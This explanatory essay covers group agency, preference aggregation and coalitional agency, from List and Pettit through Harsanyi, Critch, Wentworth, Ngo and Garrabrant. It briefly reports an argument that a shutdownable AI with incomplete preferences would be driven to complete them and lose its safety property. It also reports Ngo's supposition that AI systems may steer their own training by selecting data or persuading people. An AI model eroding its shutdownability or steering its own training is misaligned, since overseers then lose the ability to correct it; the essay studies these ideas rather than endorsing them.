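List and Pettit argue that groups have reason to bind themselves to such a rule, even though doing so may seem perverse, because many groups have to justify their decisions to members or outsiders with reasons they are prepared to stand by. A promotions committee would struggle to justify turning down a candidate who it agreed met every criterion. Groups can also treat their past decisions as premises. A party that has promised lower taxes and more defence spending must then cut other spending, whatever most of its members would like, or take back one of its promises.

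Different members can also settle different premises. Engineers might judge whether a danger is serious while accountants judge whether the company can afford a guard against it. *Group Agency* allows for such distributed procedures. They fit a large retailer better than a vote of the whole staff, since a packer can belong to the company without having an opinion on most of its decisions.

The premise-driven approach doesn't specify which propositions a group should use as premises. A judge who is surer that the defendant isn't liable than of anything about the contract could use the defendant's non-liability as a premise, and infer that the contract was invalid or that nobody breached it. List and Pettit accept that people will often disagree about which premises to use. This disagreement matters because whoever chooses the premises may also determine the verdict.

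### A mind made of nothing extra

The workers' company has an agenda that includes a purchase none of its owners supports. List and Pettit need to show that this agenda belongs to an agent, and they use a definition close to Dennett's. According to *Group Agency*, an agent has representations of how things are and motivations that specify how things should be, and it can process both so that it intervenes when the world doesn't match its motivations. The company qualifies if it judges that the danger is serious, aims to keep its workers safe, and buys the guard as a result.

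The company's judgements depend on the workers in some way. Philosophers say that one set of facts supervenes on another if the first can't differ unless the second does too. In *Group Agency and Supervenience* (2006), List and Pettit argue that a group's judgements depend on its members' judgements taken as a whole set, not proposition by proposition. They reject the simpler view that the company's judgement about the pay rise supervenes on the workers' judgements about the pay rise.

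In a second company, all three workers consider the danger trivial, so they too unanimously oppose giving up the pay rise, and their company keeps it. The workers in the two companies agree about the pay rise, but the companies reach opposite decisions. To predict what either company will do, an observer has to know what the workers think about the danger, the guard and the money, not what they think about giving up the pay rise.

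List and Pettit think only this kind of dependence will work, because they want a group agent to be rational whatever consistent opinions its members hold. By their theorem, a group can't guarantee such rationality if it bases its judgement on each proposition only on its members' judgements on that proposition, and treats its members and its questions even-handedly. They infer that group agents are, in a phrase Tuomela quotes, "agents in their own right with minds of their own".

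On this view, a group needs nothing beyond its members' attitudes and the procedure to have a mind of its own. List and Pettit reject what Pettit calls animation theory, which Townsend explains as the view that a transcendent force turns a collection of people into a single agent. A company's judgement that a danger is serious is real in the sense that it plays roughly the same role in the company as such a judgement plays in a person, who might, for example, respond by rewiring the kitchen.

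In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List adds an argument from scientific practice. We believe in gravity because physics can't explain certain phenomena without it. Economists apply models of rational choice to firms, and scholars of international relations applied them to the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. If we can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, he argues, we have a provisional reason to believe that they are agents. A better theory might remove that reason, but deep conflict among the members would not, as long as we still can't explain the group's behavior otherwise. List agrees that cooperation isn't enough for group agency, since strikers can share intentions of the kind Bratman and Gilbert describe without forming a group agent.

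### Whether the members explain everything

*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) claims that List and Pettit's main argument is invalid. List and Pettit say that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about their members, and that nobody can predict the group facts from the member facts. But this doesn't follow from the fact that a group often believes what few of its members believe, or from the fact that its belief about one proposition depends on members' attitudes to other propositions. In the workers' company, for example, anyone who knows how the workers voted on the premises and which rule they use can easily predict the decision.

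According to Tuomela, *Group Agency* defends treating a group as an agent mainly on practical grounds. Deriving what a group thinks from what its members think is complicated, and many different patterns of opinion produce the same group judgement. This is a good reason to treat a government with thousands of officials as one agent, but a weak reason to treat a court of three that way, and much of the argument relies on small cases like the court.

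Another objection is that a group's so-called beliefs are only the output of its rules. A spreadsheet could apply the premise-driven procedure, and Tuomela points out that the members, or at least some individuals, decide which procedure the group uses. Pettit says that corporate persons are made, not born, and Townsend presses him on who makes them. If the members do, their decisions seem to be the real explanation of the group's beliefs. The three workers could meet the next morning, discover that they all want the pay rise, and overturn the decision, so the company's judgement lasts only as long as they would rather follow the procedure than have the money.

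A single application of a rule is not a mind, but the definition in *Group Agency* also requires the group to act on its judgements. Suppose the company insures itself against electrocution, trains new staff to avoid it, and reconsiders the matter when an inspector finds that the wiring is sound. Its judgement is then connected to evidence and action as a belief would be. The workers' power to abolish the procedure doesn't show that the company has no beliefs while the procedure lasts.

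Some critics accept that talk of group agents is useful but consider it a fiction. Pettit, in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects three versions of this view. In the expressive version, a sentence such as "The airline wants to cut costs" is a metaphor. In the pragmatic version, the agency really belongs to one or more individuals, such as the chief executive. In the theoretical version, group agents are dispensable in our theory of society. The workers' company is a problem for the pragmatic version, because nobody in it judges that the company should give up the pay rise. The theoretical version is harder to answer. List's argument from economics and international relations depends on the claim that explanations in terms of individuals would fail, and the success of a model that treats a firm as one agent doesn't show that they would.

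Moen gives the most specific reason to think that such explanations do better, arguing that members interact strategically. Judge 1 can see that the premise-driven approach will make the defendant liable. If she insincerely votes that there was no valid contract, the contract premise fails two to one and the defendant goes free. The court is then on record as judging that there was no contract, although two of its judges think there was one. An observer who took the court for a single sincere reasoner would be puzzled until they learned what Judge 1 wanted.

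In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit recognise that members may put their own advantage first, and they say that a well-designed group should be incentive-compatible, so that members have no reason to manipulate it. Judge 1 has a motive to lie only if she cares more about the verdict than about answering each question truthfully, and a court can try to appoint judges with the opposite priorities. Still, Moen's objection shows that a group agent is more fragile than the theorem suggests, because the premise-driven procedure guarantees that the court's judgements will be consistent, but not that they will reflect what the judges believe.

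### Companies, machines and responsibility

If a group can have its own judgements, it might also deserve blame for its actions. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that some organised groups can be responsible for what they do, and that this responsibility doesn't reduce to that of their members. Suppose a manufacturer sells a heater that starts fires. The engineers relied on test results that were reasonable at the time, the managers relied on the engineers, and no individual did much wrong. Blaming only individuals leaves what List calls a responsibility gap, because the harm is greater than the blame they deserve. If the manufacturer is itself a moral agent, it can bear the remaining blame.

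Not every agent is fit to be held responsible. A cat acts on its beliefs and desires, but we don't blame it for what it does. *Group Agency* connects being a person, in the relevant sense, with being able to make commitments and keep them. Companies make such commitments whenever they sign contracts. Tuomela objects that the book lists three necessary conditions for being fit to be held responsible, then treats them as sufficient without argument.

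List thinks that AI systems raise the same questions as companies, because both are non-human agents that people have built and that can make important decisions on their own. He even suggests that we can regard group agency as a special case of artificial intelligence. To support the comparison, he likens Dennett's test for agency to Alan Turing's test for intelligence, which a machine passes if an observer can't tell its behaviour from that of an intelligent being. In both tests the observer judges the system by its behaviour, whether neurons, circuits or committees produce it.

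List extends the parallel to responsibility. A driverless car might injure someone even though its owner and its maker both took reasonable care, which would leave a gap in responsibility like the one in the heater case. He tentatively argues that AI systems, like companies, could under certain conditions qualify as responsible moral agents with limited rights and legal personhood. They would have to reason about what they ought to do, as well as act on beliefs and goals. He proposes that regulators let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if either engineers have built them to function as moral agents or an arrangement transfers liability for their actions to someone else.

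*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List, objects that the demand for moral AI is too onerous, because meeting it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also expresses doubt that transferring liability alone fills a responsibility gap. A contract can settle who pays for the injury, but showing that the people who pay are also responsible takes a separate argument.

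The comparison is also weaker for punishment than for agency. A fine on a manufacturer costs its shareholders money, and they can replace the managers. The driverless car has no members who could respond this way. Groups that include both people and AI systems are a harder case. At the Institute for Ethics in AI's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, David Storrs-Fox gave a talk on whether such a group can be blameworthy.

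### Whether a group could feel anything

A company can judge that a danger is serious without feeling afraid. List and Pettit's argument concerns judgements, goals and actions, so someone can accept it and still deny that groups are conscious. List thinks that a conscious AI system, meaning one that there is something it is like to be, might have a claim to a stronger moral status, but he considered this very hypothetical when he wrote.

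In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2015) thinks that materialists, who hold that everything is physical, have less reason than they suppose to deny that groups are conscious. Materialists generally think that rabbits are conscious because their biology is so much like ours. They probably also think that aliens who behaved very much like us would be conscious, even if their bodies were quite different inside. Schwitzgebel thinks that denying this would be prejudice in favour of Earth. But one of these aliens might have a brain in several separate parts that communicated by radio. A materialist who accepts that this alien is conscious can't deny that a group is conscious merely because its parts are spread out in space.

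Schwitzgebel then argues that the United States, considered as a physical thing with people among its parts, has the features that materialists usually look for. It processes a great deal of information and pursues sophisticated goals. Its internal representations respond to its surroundings, and no outside user has assigned them their meaning. It also monitors, reports on and criticizes its own condition, as when it takes a census. In his 2016 reply to Kammerer, *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, he says that the country meets all plausible materialist criteria.

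One response is that the United States isn't a single thing in the relevant sense. Schwitzgebel answers in a 2012 draft that there seems to be no principled reason to deny that a being is a single thing when its parts are far apart but closely exchange information. A critic can still question how closely citizens exchange information. Whether millions of them are integrated in the way a brain is is partly an empirical question, and publishing a national census isn't enough to show that they are.

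In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), François Kammerer tries to avoid that conclusion with the principle that, roughly, a group isn't conscious if it has conscious members who stand in a certain relation to it. The idea has some appeal because the people who compile the census, for example, understand what they are doing, and their understanding seems enough to explain the result.

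Schwitzgebel has three concerns about the principle. First, it may not rule out consciousness in every existing group. Second, it makes a group's consciousness depend, oddly, on details of what goes on inside its members. If tiny conscious creatures took over the work of a woman's neurons and her behaviour stayed the same, it would be strange if she stopped being conscious because the creatures had begun to understand what they were doing for her. Third, the principle looks ad hoc, as though meant to avoid an unwelcome answer.

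When Schwitzgebel announced his draft in *New Paper in Draft* (2012), he left open four responses to the conclusion that the United States is conscious. A materialist could accept the conclusion, or take its absurdity as a reason to reject materialism. One could also look for a good justification for accepting materialism while denying the conclusion, as Kammerer later did, or become sceptical of this whole way of doing metaphysics. The sceptical response has a good deal in its favour, because the argument depends on our confidence about imaginary aliens, and nobody can check whether that confidence is justified.

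## The view that a rational coalition becomes a single utility maximiser

List and Pettit proved that no even-handed voting rule can always turn the rational judgements of a group's members into rational judgements for the group. Decision theorists have had more success combining goals. On their standard view, when agents who maximise expected utility form a coalition on the best terms they can find, the coalition also maximises expected utility. Its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, so it pursues only their goals and gives each member's some weight.

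### Harsanyi's theorem

This view rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives a precise statement. Take a fixed set of people and a finite set of outcomes, and suppose that each person ranks all the lotteries over those outcomes, and that the group has a ranking of its own. The theorem has three conditions:

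- Each member's ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility.
- The group's ranking obeys them too.
- If every member thinks one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and if some member also thinks it better, the group thinks it better.

If all three hold, the group's utility for any outcome *x* is

*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*),

where *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the members' utilities and all the weights are positive.

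A small case shows why. Ines and Karl own a café, and we can set the utility of leaving it as it is at 0 for each of them and for the café as a group. A new oven is worth 1 to Ines, 0 to Karl and *a* to the café. A new terrace is worth 0 to Ines, 1 to Karl and *b* to the café. If they toss a fair coin to choose between the two, each partner has an expected utility of ½, and the café values the toss at ½*a* + ½*b* because it obeys the axioms.

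Now suppose a new sign would be worth exactly ½ to each partner. Both are indifferent between the sign and the toss, so the café must be too, and its utility for the sign must also be ½*a* + ½*b*, which is *a* times Ines's utility plus *b* times Karl's. Other lotteries determine the café's utility for other outcomes in the same way. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* stresses that the theorem depends on uncertainty. Without the coin, nothing would link the café's utility for the sign to its utilities for the oven and the terrace.

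The argument about the sign used only the partners' shared indifference, which was Harsanyi's original condition according to *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. That is enough for a weighted sum, but *b* could still be negative, in which case the café would want Karl to do badly. *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* gives stronger conditions that rule this out. If the group must agree whenever all its members think one lottery is at least as good as another, no weight is negative. The full condition above makes every weight positive.

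A large weight doesn't show that Karl counts for more than Ines unless someone has found a way to put their utilities on a common scale. If we multiplied all of Karl's utilities by ten, they would predict the same choices, and if we also divided his weight by ten, the café's ranking would stay the same.

Harsanyi offered the theorem as a defence of utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the utilities that describe a person's choices between gambles need not measure how well that person's life goes. Greaves defends Harsanyi, arguing that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory supplied one. Predicting what a coalition will do doesn't require settling this dispute, because it requires only utilities that describe the members' choices.

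The condition that the group itself obeys the axioms is a bigger problem. The family that prefers to toss a coin for a violin violates it, and Greaves notes that several critics doubt whether a group's ranking has to satisfy it. Harsanyi identified which utility function a group must have if it has one, but he did not show that a coalition will come to have one.

### The argument from the best available deal

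An argument about bargaining fills this gap. A deal is Pareto-optimal if no other deal would be better for one party without being worse for another. Agents negotiating a merger have no reason to accept a deal that isn't Pareto-optimal, because some other deal would be better for at least one of them and worse for none.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that every Pareto-optimal deal between two parties amounts to maximising a weighted sum of their expected utilities. The parties set up an agent, such as a robot or a corporation, to act for them. Any policy for this agent gives each party some expected utility, so we can plot it as a point on a graph with one party's utility on each axis. The parties can also choose between two policies by lottery, so every point on the straight line between two available points is also available. The available points therefore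 form a shape without dents, so at any Pareto-optimal point we can lay a ruler against the shape's edge without cutting into it. The ruler's slope gives a pair of weights for which no available point has a higher weighted sum than that one.

This argument assumes only that each party cares about its own expected utility and that lotteries are possible, not that the coalition obeys the axioms.

Suppose two breweries are about to merge. They can close the second brewery's site, which is worth 10 to the first brewery and 0 to the second, or close the first brewery's site, which is worth 0 to the first and 10 to the second. Or they can keep both open, which is worth 7 to each. If the merged firm weights the first brewery's utility by *w* and the second's by 1 − *w*, these plans score 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 7. It will keep both sites open if *w* is between 0.3 and 0.7.

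If the first brewery is the stronger negotiator, they might settle on 8.5 for it and 3.5 for the second. A fair coin toss between closing the second site and keeping both open gives those values on average, though none of the three plans does so alone. This point lies on a flat stretch of the frontier, the line of Pareto-optimal points. At the matching weight, *w* = 0.7, both plans score 7, so the merged firm is indifferent between them and needs the coin to choose. In a discussion of Ngo's theory, someone who put this argument to him concluded that the parties will merge directly into a utility maximiser if the frontier is curved, or toss a coin to decide which maximiser to become if it is flat. The same person expected agents with realistic preferences to have curved frontiers, so that they would rarely need the coin.

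The argument doesn't determine which Pareto-optimal policy the parties will agree to. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that serving one party and ignoring the other is Pareto-optimal, but no one would expect two nations to sign such a deal. Each party has a fallback, which is what it could get without a deal, and won't accept less. Where the Pareto frontier is flat, the weights also don't determine which point the merged agent will reach, and some of those points may give a party less than its fallback. Critch suggests adjusting the utilities very slightly so that the frontier curves.

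### Alice, Bob and the cakes

Ngo tests the standard view on a case where the whole frontier is flat. Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and value the tenth cake as much as the first. Suppose they have ten cakes and merge into an agent that gives Alice's utility a weight of *w* and Bob's 1 − *w*. If Alice gets *a* cakes, the weighted sum is

*wa* + (1 − *w*)(10 − *a*) = (2*w* − 1)*a* + 10(1 − *w*).

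If *w* is more than one half, giving a cake to Alice instead of Bob raises the sum, so she gets all ten. If *w* is less than one half, Bob gets all ten. If *w* is one half, the sum is 5 however they divide the cakes, and the merged agent doesn't care who gets them.

Bob would reject the first arrangement, and Alice would reject the second. Ngo thinks the third is too fragile. An indifferent agent might happen to split the cakes evenly, but it would give Bob everything if a stranger offered it one extra crumb to do so. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for all ten cakes, but an expected utility maximiser can't prefer the toss to both of its possible results, and the loser would have a strong incentive to back out.

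Part of the trouble comes from the linear utilities. If each person's utility were the square root of the number of cakes they got, equal weights would give them five each. If Alice's weight were twice Bob's, the merged agent would maximise 2√*a* + √(10 − *a*), and she would get eight cakes to his two. With these utilities, a small change in the weights would make only a small change in the shares.

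One of Ngo's critics made this point, but also defended the indifferent merger in the linear case. If Alice values every cake equally, she should be glad to swap one certain cake for a 50% chance of slightly more than two. She and Bob should therefore build an agent that is indifferent to which of them eats, and that gives all the cake to whoever takes fewer resources to supply.

Suppose Alice and Bob share a budget of 12. Half the time Alice's cakes cost 1 each and Bob's cost 2, and half the time the prices are reversed. If they split the budget equally, each gets six cakes when theirs are cheap and three when theirs are expensive, an average of 4.5. If the whole budget goes to whoever's cakes are cheaper, each gets twelve cakes half the time and none otherwise, an average of six. Before they know whose cakes will be cheap, both prefer the second arrangement.

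Ngo accepts this reasoning but argues that it fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. The deal gives Alice and Bob a reason to lie about what their cakes cost, and gives either of them a reason to break it on learning that no more cake is coming. A friend of Alice's could also offer the coalition cheap pies on condition that she eats them, which might shift Bob's share of the budget to her. Ngo says decision theorists treat such problems as messy details, but he takes them as a sign that the theory has left something out.

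The critic is right that the weighted sum is a good deal for parties who know each other's costs and can bind themselves in advance, but Ngo is right that most parties can't do either. The standard view therefore predicts a coalition's behaviour better when its members can check one another's claims and enforce their agreement. Business partners with shared accounts come closer to meeting these conditions than two states with secret budgets. Ngo would replace the weighted sum with procedures that reward honesty, and he has some sympathy for giving up the independence axiom.

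### Members who disagree about the facts

In Harsanyi's theorem everybody ranks the same lotteries, so the members agree on how likely each outcome is. Critch asks what happens when they disagree about this. His examples are two nations that might share one powerful AI system instead of racing to build two, and a couple with a household robot. He assumes the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

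In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a single cake. This time each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, so both prefer this to splitting the cake.

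A robot with fixed weights would never make this bet. It gives the cake to Alice if her weight is above two thirds, gives it to Bob if her weight is below one third, and splits it in between, whatever the colour. Critch and Russell check that ties at the two boundaries make no difference. To reach a Pareto-optimal deal, the robot must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and its weights must change as it learns. At each step it chooses the action that maximises

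*w*₁*P*₁(*o*)*E*₁[*u*₁] + *w*₂*P*₂(*o*)*E*₂[*u*₂].

Here *o* is what the robot has observed so far, *P*₁(*o*) is the probability that Alice's beliefs gave to those observations, and *E*₁[*u*₁] is the utility she would now expect from the action. Bob's terms work the same way.

Suppose both weights start at ½ and the cake is red. Alice had given red a probability of 90 per cent and Bob 10 per cent, so the weights become ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 and ½ × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. Rescaled to add up to one, they are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it to Bob, so she gets it. If their next forecasts are just as far apart, the ratio rises to 81 to 1 if Alice is right again and returns to 1 to 1 if Bob is right.

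The proof uses an imaginary, hidden coin toss that takes place before the robot starts work. With probability *w*₁ the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, and with probability *w*₂ it works as Bob believes and only his counts. A Pareto-optimal policy is one that would be best for a single agent in this situation. Seeing a red cake gives that agent evidence about how the coin landed, so it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of Alice's case from one half to 0.9. The robot then gives more weight to Alice's interests as well as her forecasts, whereas ordinary learning would only make it trust her forecasts more. Critch speculates that a person who contained several such outlooks might experience the shift as finding the answer to a moral question.

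When the members have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies their weights by the same factor, so the ratio between the weights stays fixed, as in Harsanyi's result. When their beliefs differ, the coalition can still look like one agent from outside, but with stranger goals. The robot behaves as if it thought red and green equally likely and wanted Alice to eat the red cakes and Bob the green ones, although neither owner wants the cakes divided that way.

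The deal also produces less total utility than splitting the cake. Whatever the colour, either Alice or Bob gets 30 and the other gets nothing, for a total of 30 instead of 40. They agree to the bet only because they hold beliefs that can't both be accurate. Greaves cites an objection from Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who argue that individuals are the final authority on their own tastes but that their beliefs about the facts deserve less deference. This is a good reason for an adviser to recommend splitting the cake, but it doesn't stop Alice and Bob from betting, since each expects to win.

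Critch's result needs strong assumptions. If Alice knows that Bob has already glimpsed the cake, she should learn from his forecast instead of betting against it, and might offer him some control over the robot in exchange for his information. Both also have reasons to misstate their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. After the robot has settled the bet, the loser may no longer want to honour the contract. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the benefits depend on the parties' willingness to uphold it.

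### A committee that nobody can exploit

The usual argument for utility maximisation is that an agent that doesn't maximise utility can be exploited. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a little for each swap, and can end up with the original drink and less money. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth argued that a coalition can avoid this without having a utility function.

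His example is a two-member committee that has a pizza and must agree unanimously to any swap. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping. They will swap a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and swap either of those for a pizza with both. But the first member vetoes swapping a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, and the second vetoes the reverse, so the committee keeps whichever it has.

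Such preferences are incomplete, because the committee neither prefers one topping to the other nor is indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would accept free swaps back and forth, but the committee refuses. It accepts a swap only if no member ends up worse off, so nobody can lead it through a series of trades that returns it to its original topping at a loss. Wentworth shows that for any finite set of options, a committee of this kind can reproduce any preferences that contain no cycles. We give each option one score per member, so that the committee prefers *B* to *A* exactly when *B* scores higher with every member. The pizza example needs two members, and more complex preferences need more.

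Financial markets are his main real-world example. Traders exploit one another's mistakes so quickly that few bargains remain, yet a market has no utility function in general. What it holds at given prices depends on who has become rich. If investors who like railways have done well, the market as a whole will hold more railway shares than if they had gone bankrupt. The market can't rank these two distributions of wealth, because the traders who would lose from a move between them would refuse it.

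### Bargaining away the vetoes

Wentworth's argument covered only choices without uncertainty, and lotteries turn out to matter a great deal. Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and a co-author retracted the claim that such committees waste nothing. They imagine sharing a pizza themselves, with these utilities:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
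| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

A few times in an evening, John and David can swap their current pizza for one with a random topping, and either can veto the swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they sometimes end the evening with mushroom when accepting those swaps might have got them pepperoni.

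Before the offers begin, they can sign a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes. Suppose that, over a hundred evenings, this turns ten mushroom evenings into anchovy evenings and ten anchovy evenings into pepperoni evenings. The net result is ten fewer mushroom evenings, ten more pepperoni evenings and the same number of anchovy evenings. Each man gains a total of 10.

The numbers usually won't balance. If David's concession turned thirty anchovy evenings into pepperoni and John's turned only ten mushroom evenings into anchovy, David would gain 20 and lose 30. They can fix this by drawing lots when they sign, so that David's concession has a one in three chance of taking effect. The expected number of anchovy evenings then stays the same, and both again expect to gain.

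The trick works whenever a group prefers *B* (pepperoni) to *A* (mushroom) but can't rank some third option *C* (anchovy) against either of them. No utility function fits such preferences, because treating *C* as equal to both would make *A* and *B* equal. The members can gain from a contract wherever this pattern occurs, so they should keep signing contracts until it is gone and the remaining preferences fit a utility function.

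Wentworth's first committee has no such gap, because it ranks plain cheese pizza lowest, each single-topping pizza above that, and the pizza with both toppings highest. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 can describe its preferences, provided that it needs some small incentive to swap one single-topping pizza for the other. His original example is therefore still valid, but it no longer counts against the standard view.

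The two men admit that their model is odd in places. Its members plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade, so they never accept a worse pizza in order to swap it for a better one later. They also have the same beliefs about which offers will come. If their beliefs differed, they might need to add bets to the contract, much as in Critch's theory.

The philosopher Elliot Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that people could safely shut down. If the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* is right, such a system would have an incentive to complete its preferences, and could lose the property that made it safe. The argument also challenges economists, most of whom think that no single utility function describes a real market. If they are right, the argument implies that traders are missing deals that would benefit all of them, and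 that anyone who arranged those deals could charge for the service.

An economist could reply that the deals are too hard to arrange. John and David can balance their contract because they know each other's tastes. If David could hide his, he would claim to find pepperoni disgusting and demand better odds. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no bargaining rules can guarantee that a buyer and a seller with private valuations will make every trade that would benefit both. If most economists are right about real markets, traders have still not bargained away all their vetoes after centuries.

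## The view that a coalition should keep its members' interests separate

Ngo thinks that agents who can't check one another's claims should keep their interests separate and agree on a way of making decisions that gives each of them some lasting control. He doubts that they should merge into a single utility maximiser. He calls his view coalitional agency and means it to apply to the parts of one mind as well as to business partners or states. In 2024 he presented it as an account of how an agent's goals change, and in 2025 as a sketch of a general theory of agency.

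### Goals that protect themselves

*Coalitional agency* (Ngo, 2024) starts from the fact that most agents have reason to preserve their goals, since an agent that comes to want something else will stop pursuing what it wants now. But an agent's goals depend on its concepts, which change as it learns. Ngo imagines a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get his soul into heaven, and who then discovers that neither exists. If he kept the goal unchanged, he would have to act on ever more convoluted guesses about what he should do if God existed after all. It would be more sensible to drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while he is alive.

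An agent therefore has reasons both to conserve its goals and to systematise them, which means replacing many particular goals with a few general ones. Ngo earlier argued that systematising might lead very intelligent AI systems to pursue one simple goal that humans would find worthless. He uses the coalitional frame to explain what might prevent this.

The frame makes three assumptions. The first is that an agent's goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and look after their own interests. The second is that the agent also has a higher-level goal of systematising its goals, and that the outcome depends on bargaining between that goal and the rest. The third is that outside incentives influence the outcome without dictating it, by affecting the strength of each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements. So a simple goal can keep its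 influence among much cleverer ones if it secured that influence early. Ngo says that his childhood goals still affect what he does, and he compares this to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since.

He admits that all three assumptions are open to doubt. Few goals seem to understand their situation. According to *Notes on Compositional Agency*, Ngo makes such understanding the test for a subagent, so a part qualifies only if it responds strategically to its place in the wider world. A person's religious outlook might qualify, while a blink reflex would not.

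The second assumption seems wrong for AI systems that developers adjust by an automatic procedure, because the systems cannot influence how their goals change. Ngo replies that they may gain some influence in the long run, for example by selecting their training data or by persuading people to change the training.

It is also unclear what could make an agreement between parts of one mind binding. Ngo argues that an agent who breaks its past self's promises can hardly expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. He adds that such promises are usually easy to keep, because the later self is smarter and richer. This gives a woman good reason to keep a childhood promise to herself to take a trip, but less reason to keep one she made at fifteen to marry a particular man.

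Even when someone enforces agreements, it matters how easily the parties can leave. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) models agents who merge step by step through nested binding agreements. If merging brings long-run gains and the agents divide those gains rather than each period's payoff, all *n* agents form one coalition within *n* − 1 moves. The paper also advises designers of software agents to let agreements end only by unanimous consent, if they can. But the model contains no private information, mistakes or changes in the environment, so its agents never regret being unable to leave, whereas Ngo's believer would.

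### Multiplying utilities instead of adding them

Ngo took some of his inspiration from Garrabrant, who argues that a group can be rational without obeying the independence axiom. Dividing a cake between Alice and Bob illustrates the main idea. If Alice gets a fraction *x*, her utility is *x* and Bob's is 1 − *x*. The sum is 1 however they cut it, so an agent that maximises the sum has no reason to prefer an even split. The product, *x*(1 − *x*), is 0.25 for an even split, 0.24 for a 60–40 split and 0.09 for a 90–10 split, so an agent that maximises the product cuts the cake in half.

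This method is called Nash bargaining, after the mathematician John Nash. Strictly, the agent maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. If Alice could get a fifth of the cake without Bob's agreement and Bob could get nothing without hers, the agent would maximise (*x* − 0.2)(1 − *x*) and give Alice 0.6, which is her fallback plus half of the remaining cake. The method can also give the parties unequal weights. If both fallbacks are zero and the weights are *w* and 1 − *w*, the agent maximises *x*^*w*(1 − *x*)^(1 − *w*), and Alice gets a share of *w*. With a weight of 0.6 she gets 60 per cent of the cake, whereas maximising a weighted sum would give her all of it.

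Garrabrant (2022), in *The Geometric Expectation*, treats Nash bargaining as one case of a more general operation. An ordinary expectation multiplies each value by its probability and adds up the results. A geometric expectation raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results:

*G*[*f*] = *f*(*x*₁)^*P*(*x*₁) × *f*(*x*₂)^*P*(*x*₂) × … × *f*(*x*ₙ)^*P*(*x*ₙ).

To apply this to a coalition, you imagine not knowing which member you are. You work out each member's expected utility in the usual way, then take the geometric expectation over who you might be. Gamblers who follow the Kelly rule similarly maximise the geometric expectation of their wealth.

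Because the method multiplies utilities, it needs no common scale for Alice's and Bob's. Doubling all of Alice's utilities would double every product and leave the ranking unchanged. But the method does need a meaningful zero. In a discussion of Garrabrant's post, a reader considers a coin toss for either one cent or $100. The geometric expectation of the prize is √(0.01 × 100), or $1, so the toss looks almost worthless. For someone with $1,000 in savings, the geometric expectation of total wealth is about $1,048.81, so the toss is worth nearly $49. In a coalition, the members' fallbacks set the zero, which gives members a reason to exaggerate their fallbacks. If Alice persuaded Bob that hers was 0.4, she would get 0.7 of the cake.

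### A couple who break the independence axiom

If nobody can cut the cake, giving it to Alice yields a product of 1 × 0 = 0, and so does giving it to Bob. A fair coin toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025) explains that a product, unlike a sum, can favour such mixtures. An expected utility maximiser can't prefer the toss to both of its results, so Garrabrant gives up the independence axiom.

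His main argument against independence concerns a married couple, again Alice and Bob, who are choosing where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80 per cent chance of a wonderful job in California. Garrabrant gives no numbers, but these would fit his story:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 |
| California | 2 | 10 |

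If California were not an option, the products would be 3 for Atlanta and 8 for Boston, so the couple would choose Boston. But they have to decide now where they will go if the job falls through. If they choose Boston as the reserve, Alice expects 2 and Bob expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, for a product of 17.6. If they choose Atlanta, she expects 2.2 and he expects 8.2, for a product of 18.04. Atlanta has the higher product because Bob's prospects are already so good, so they choose it. This reversal violates the independence axiom, since the chance of California is the same under both plans.

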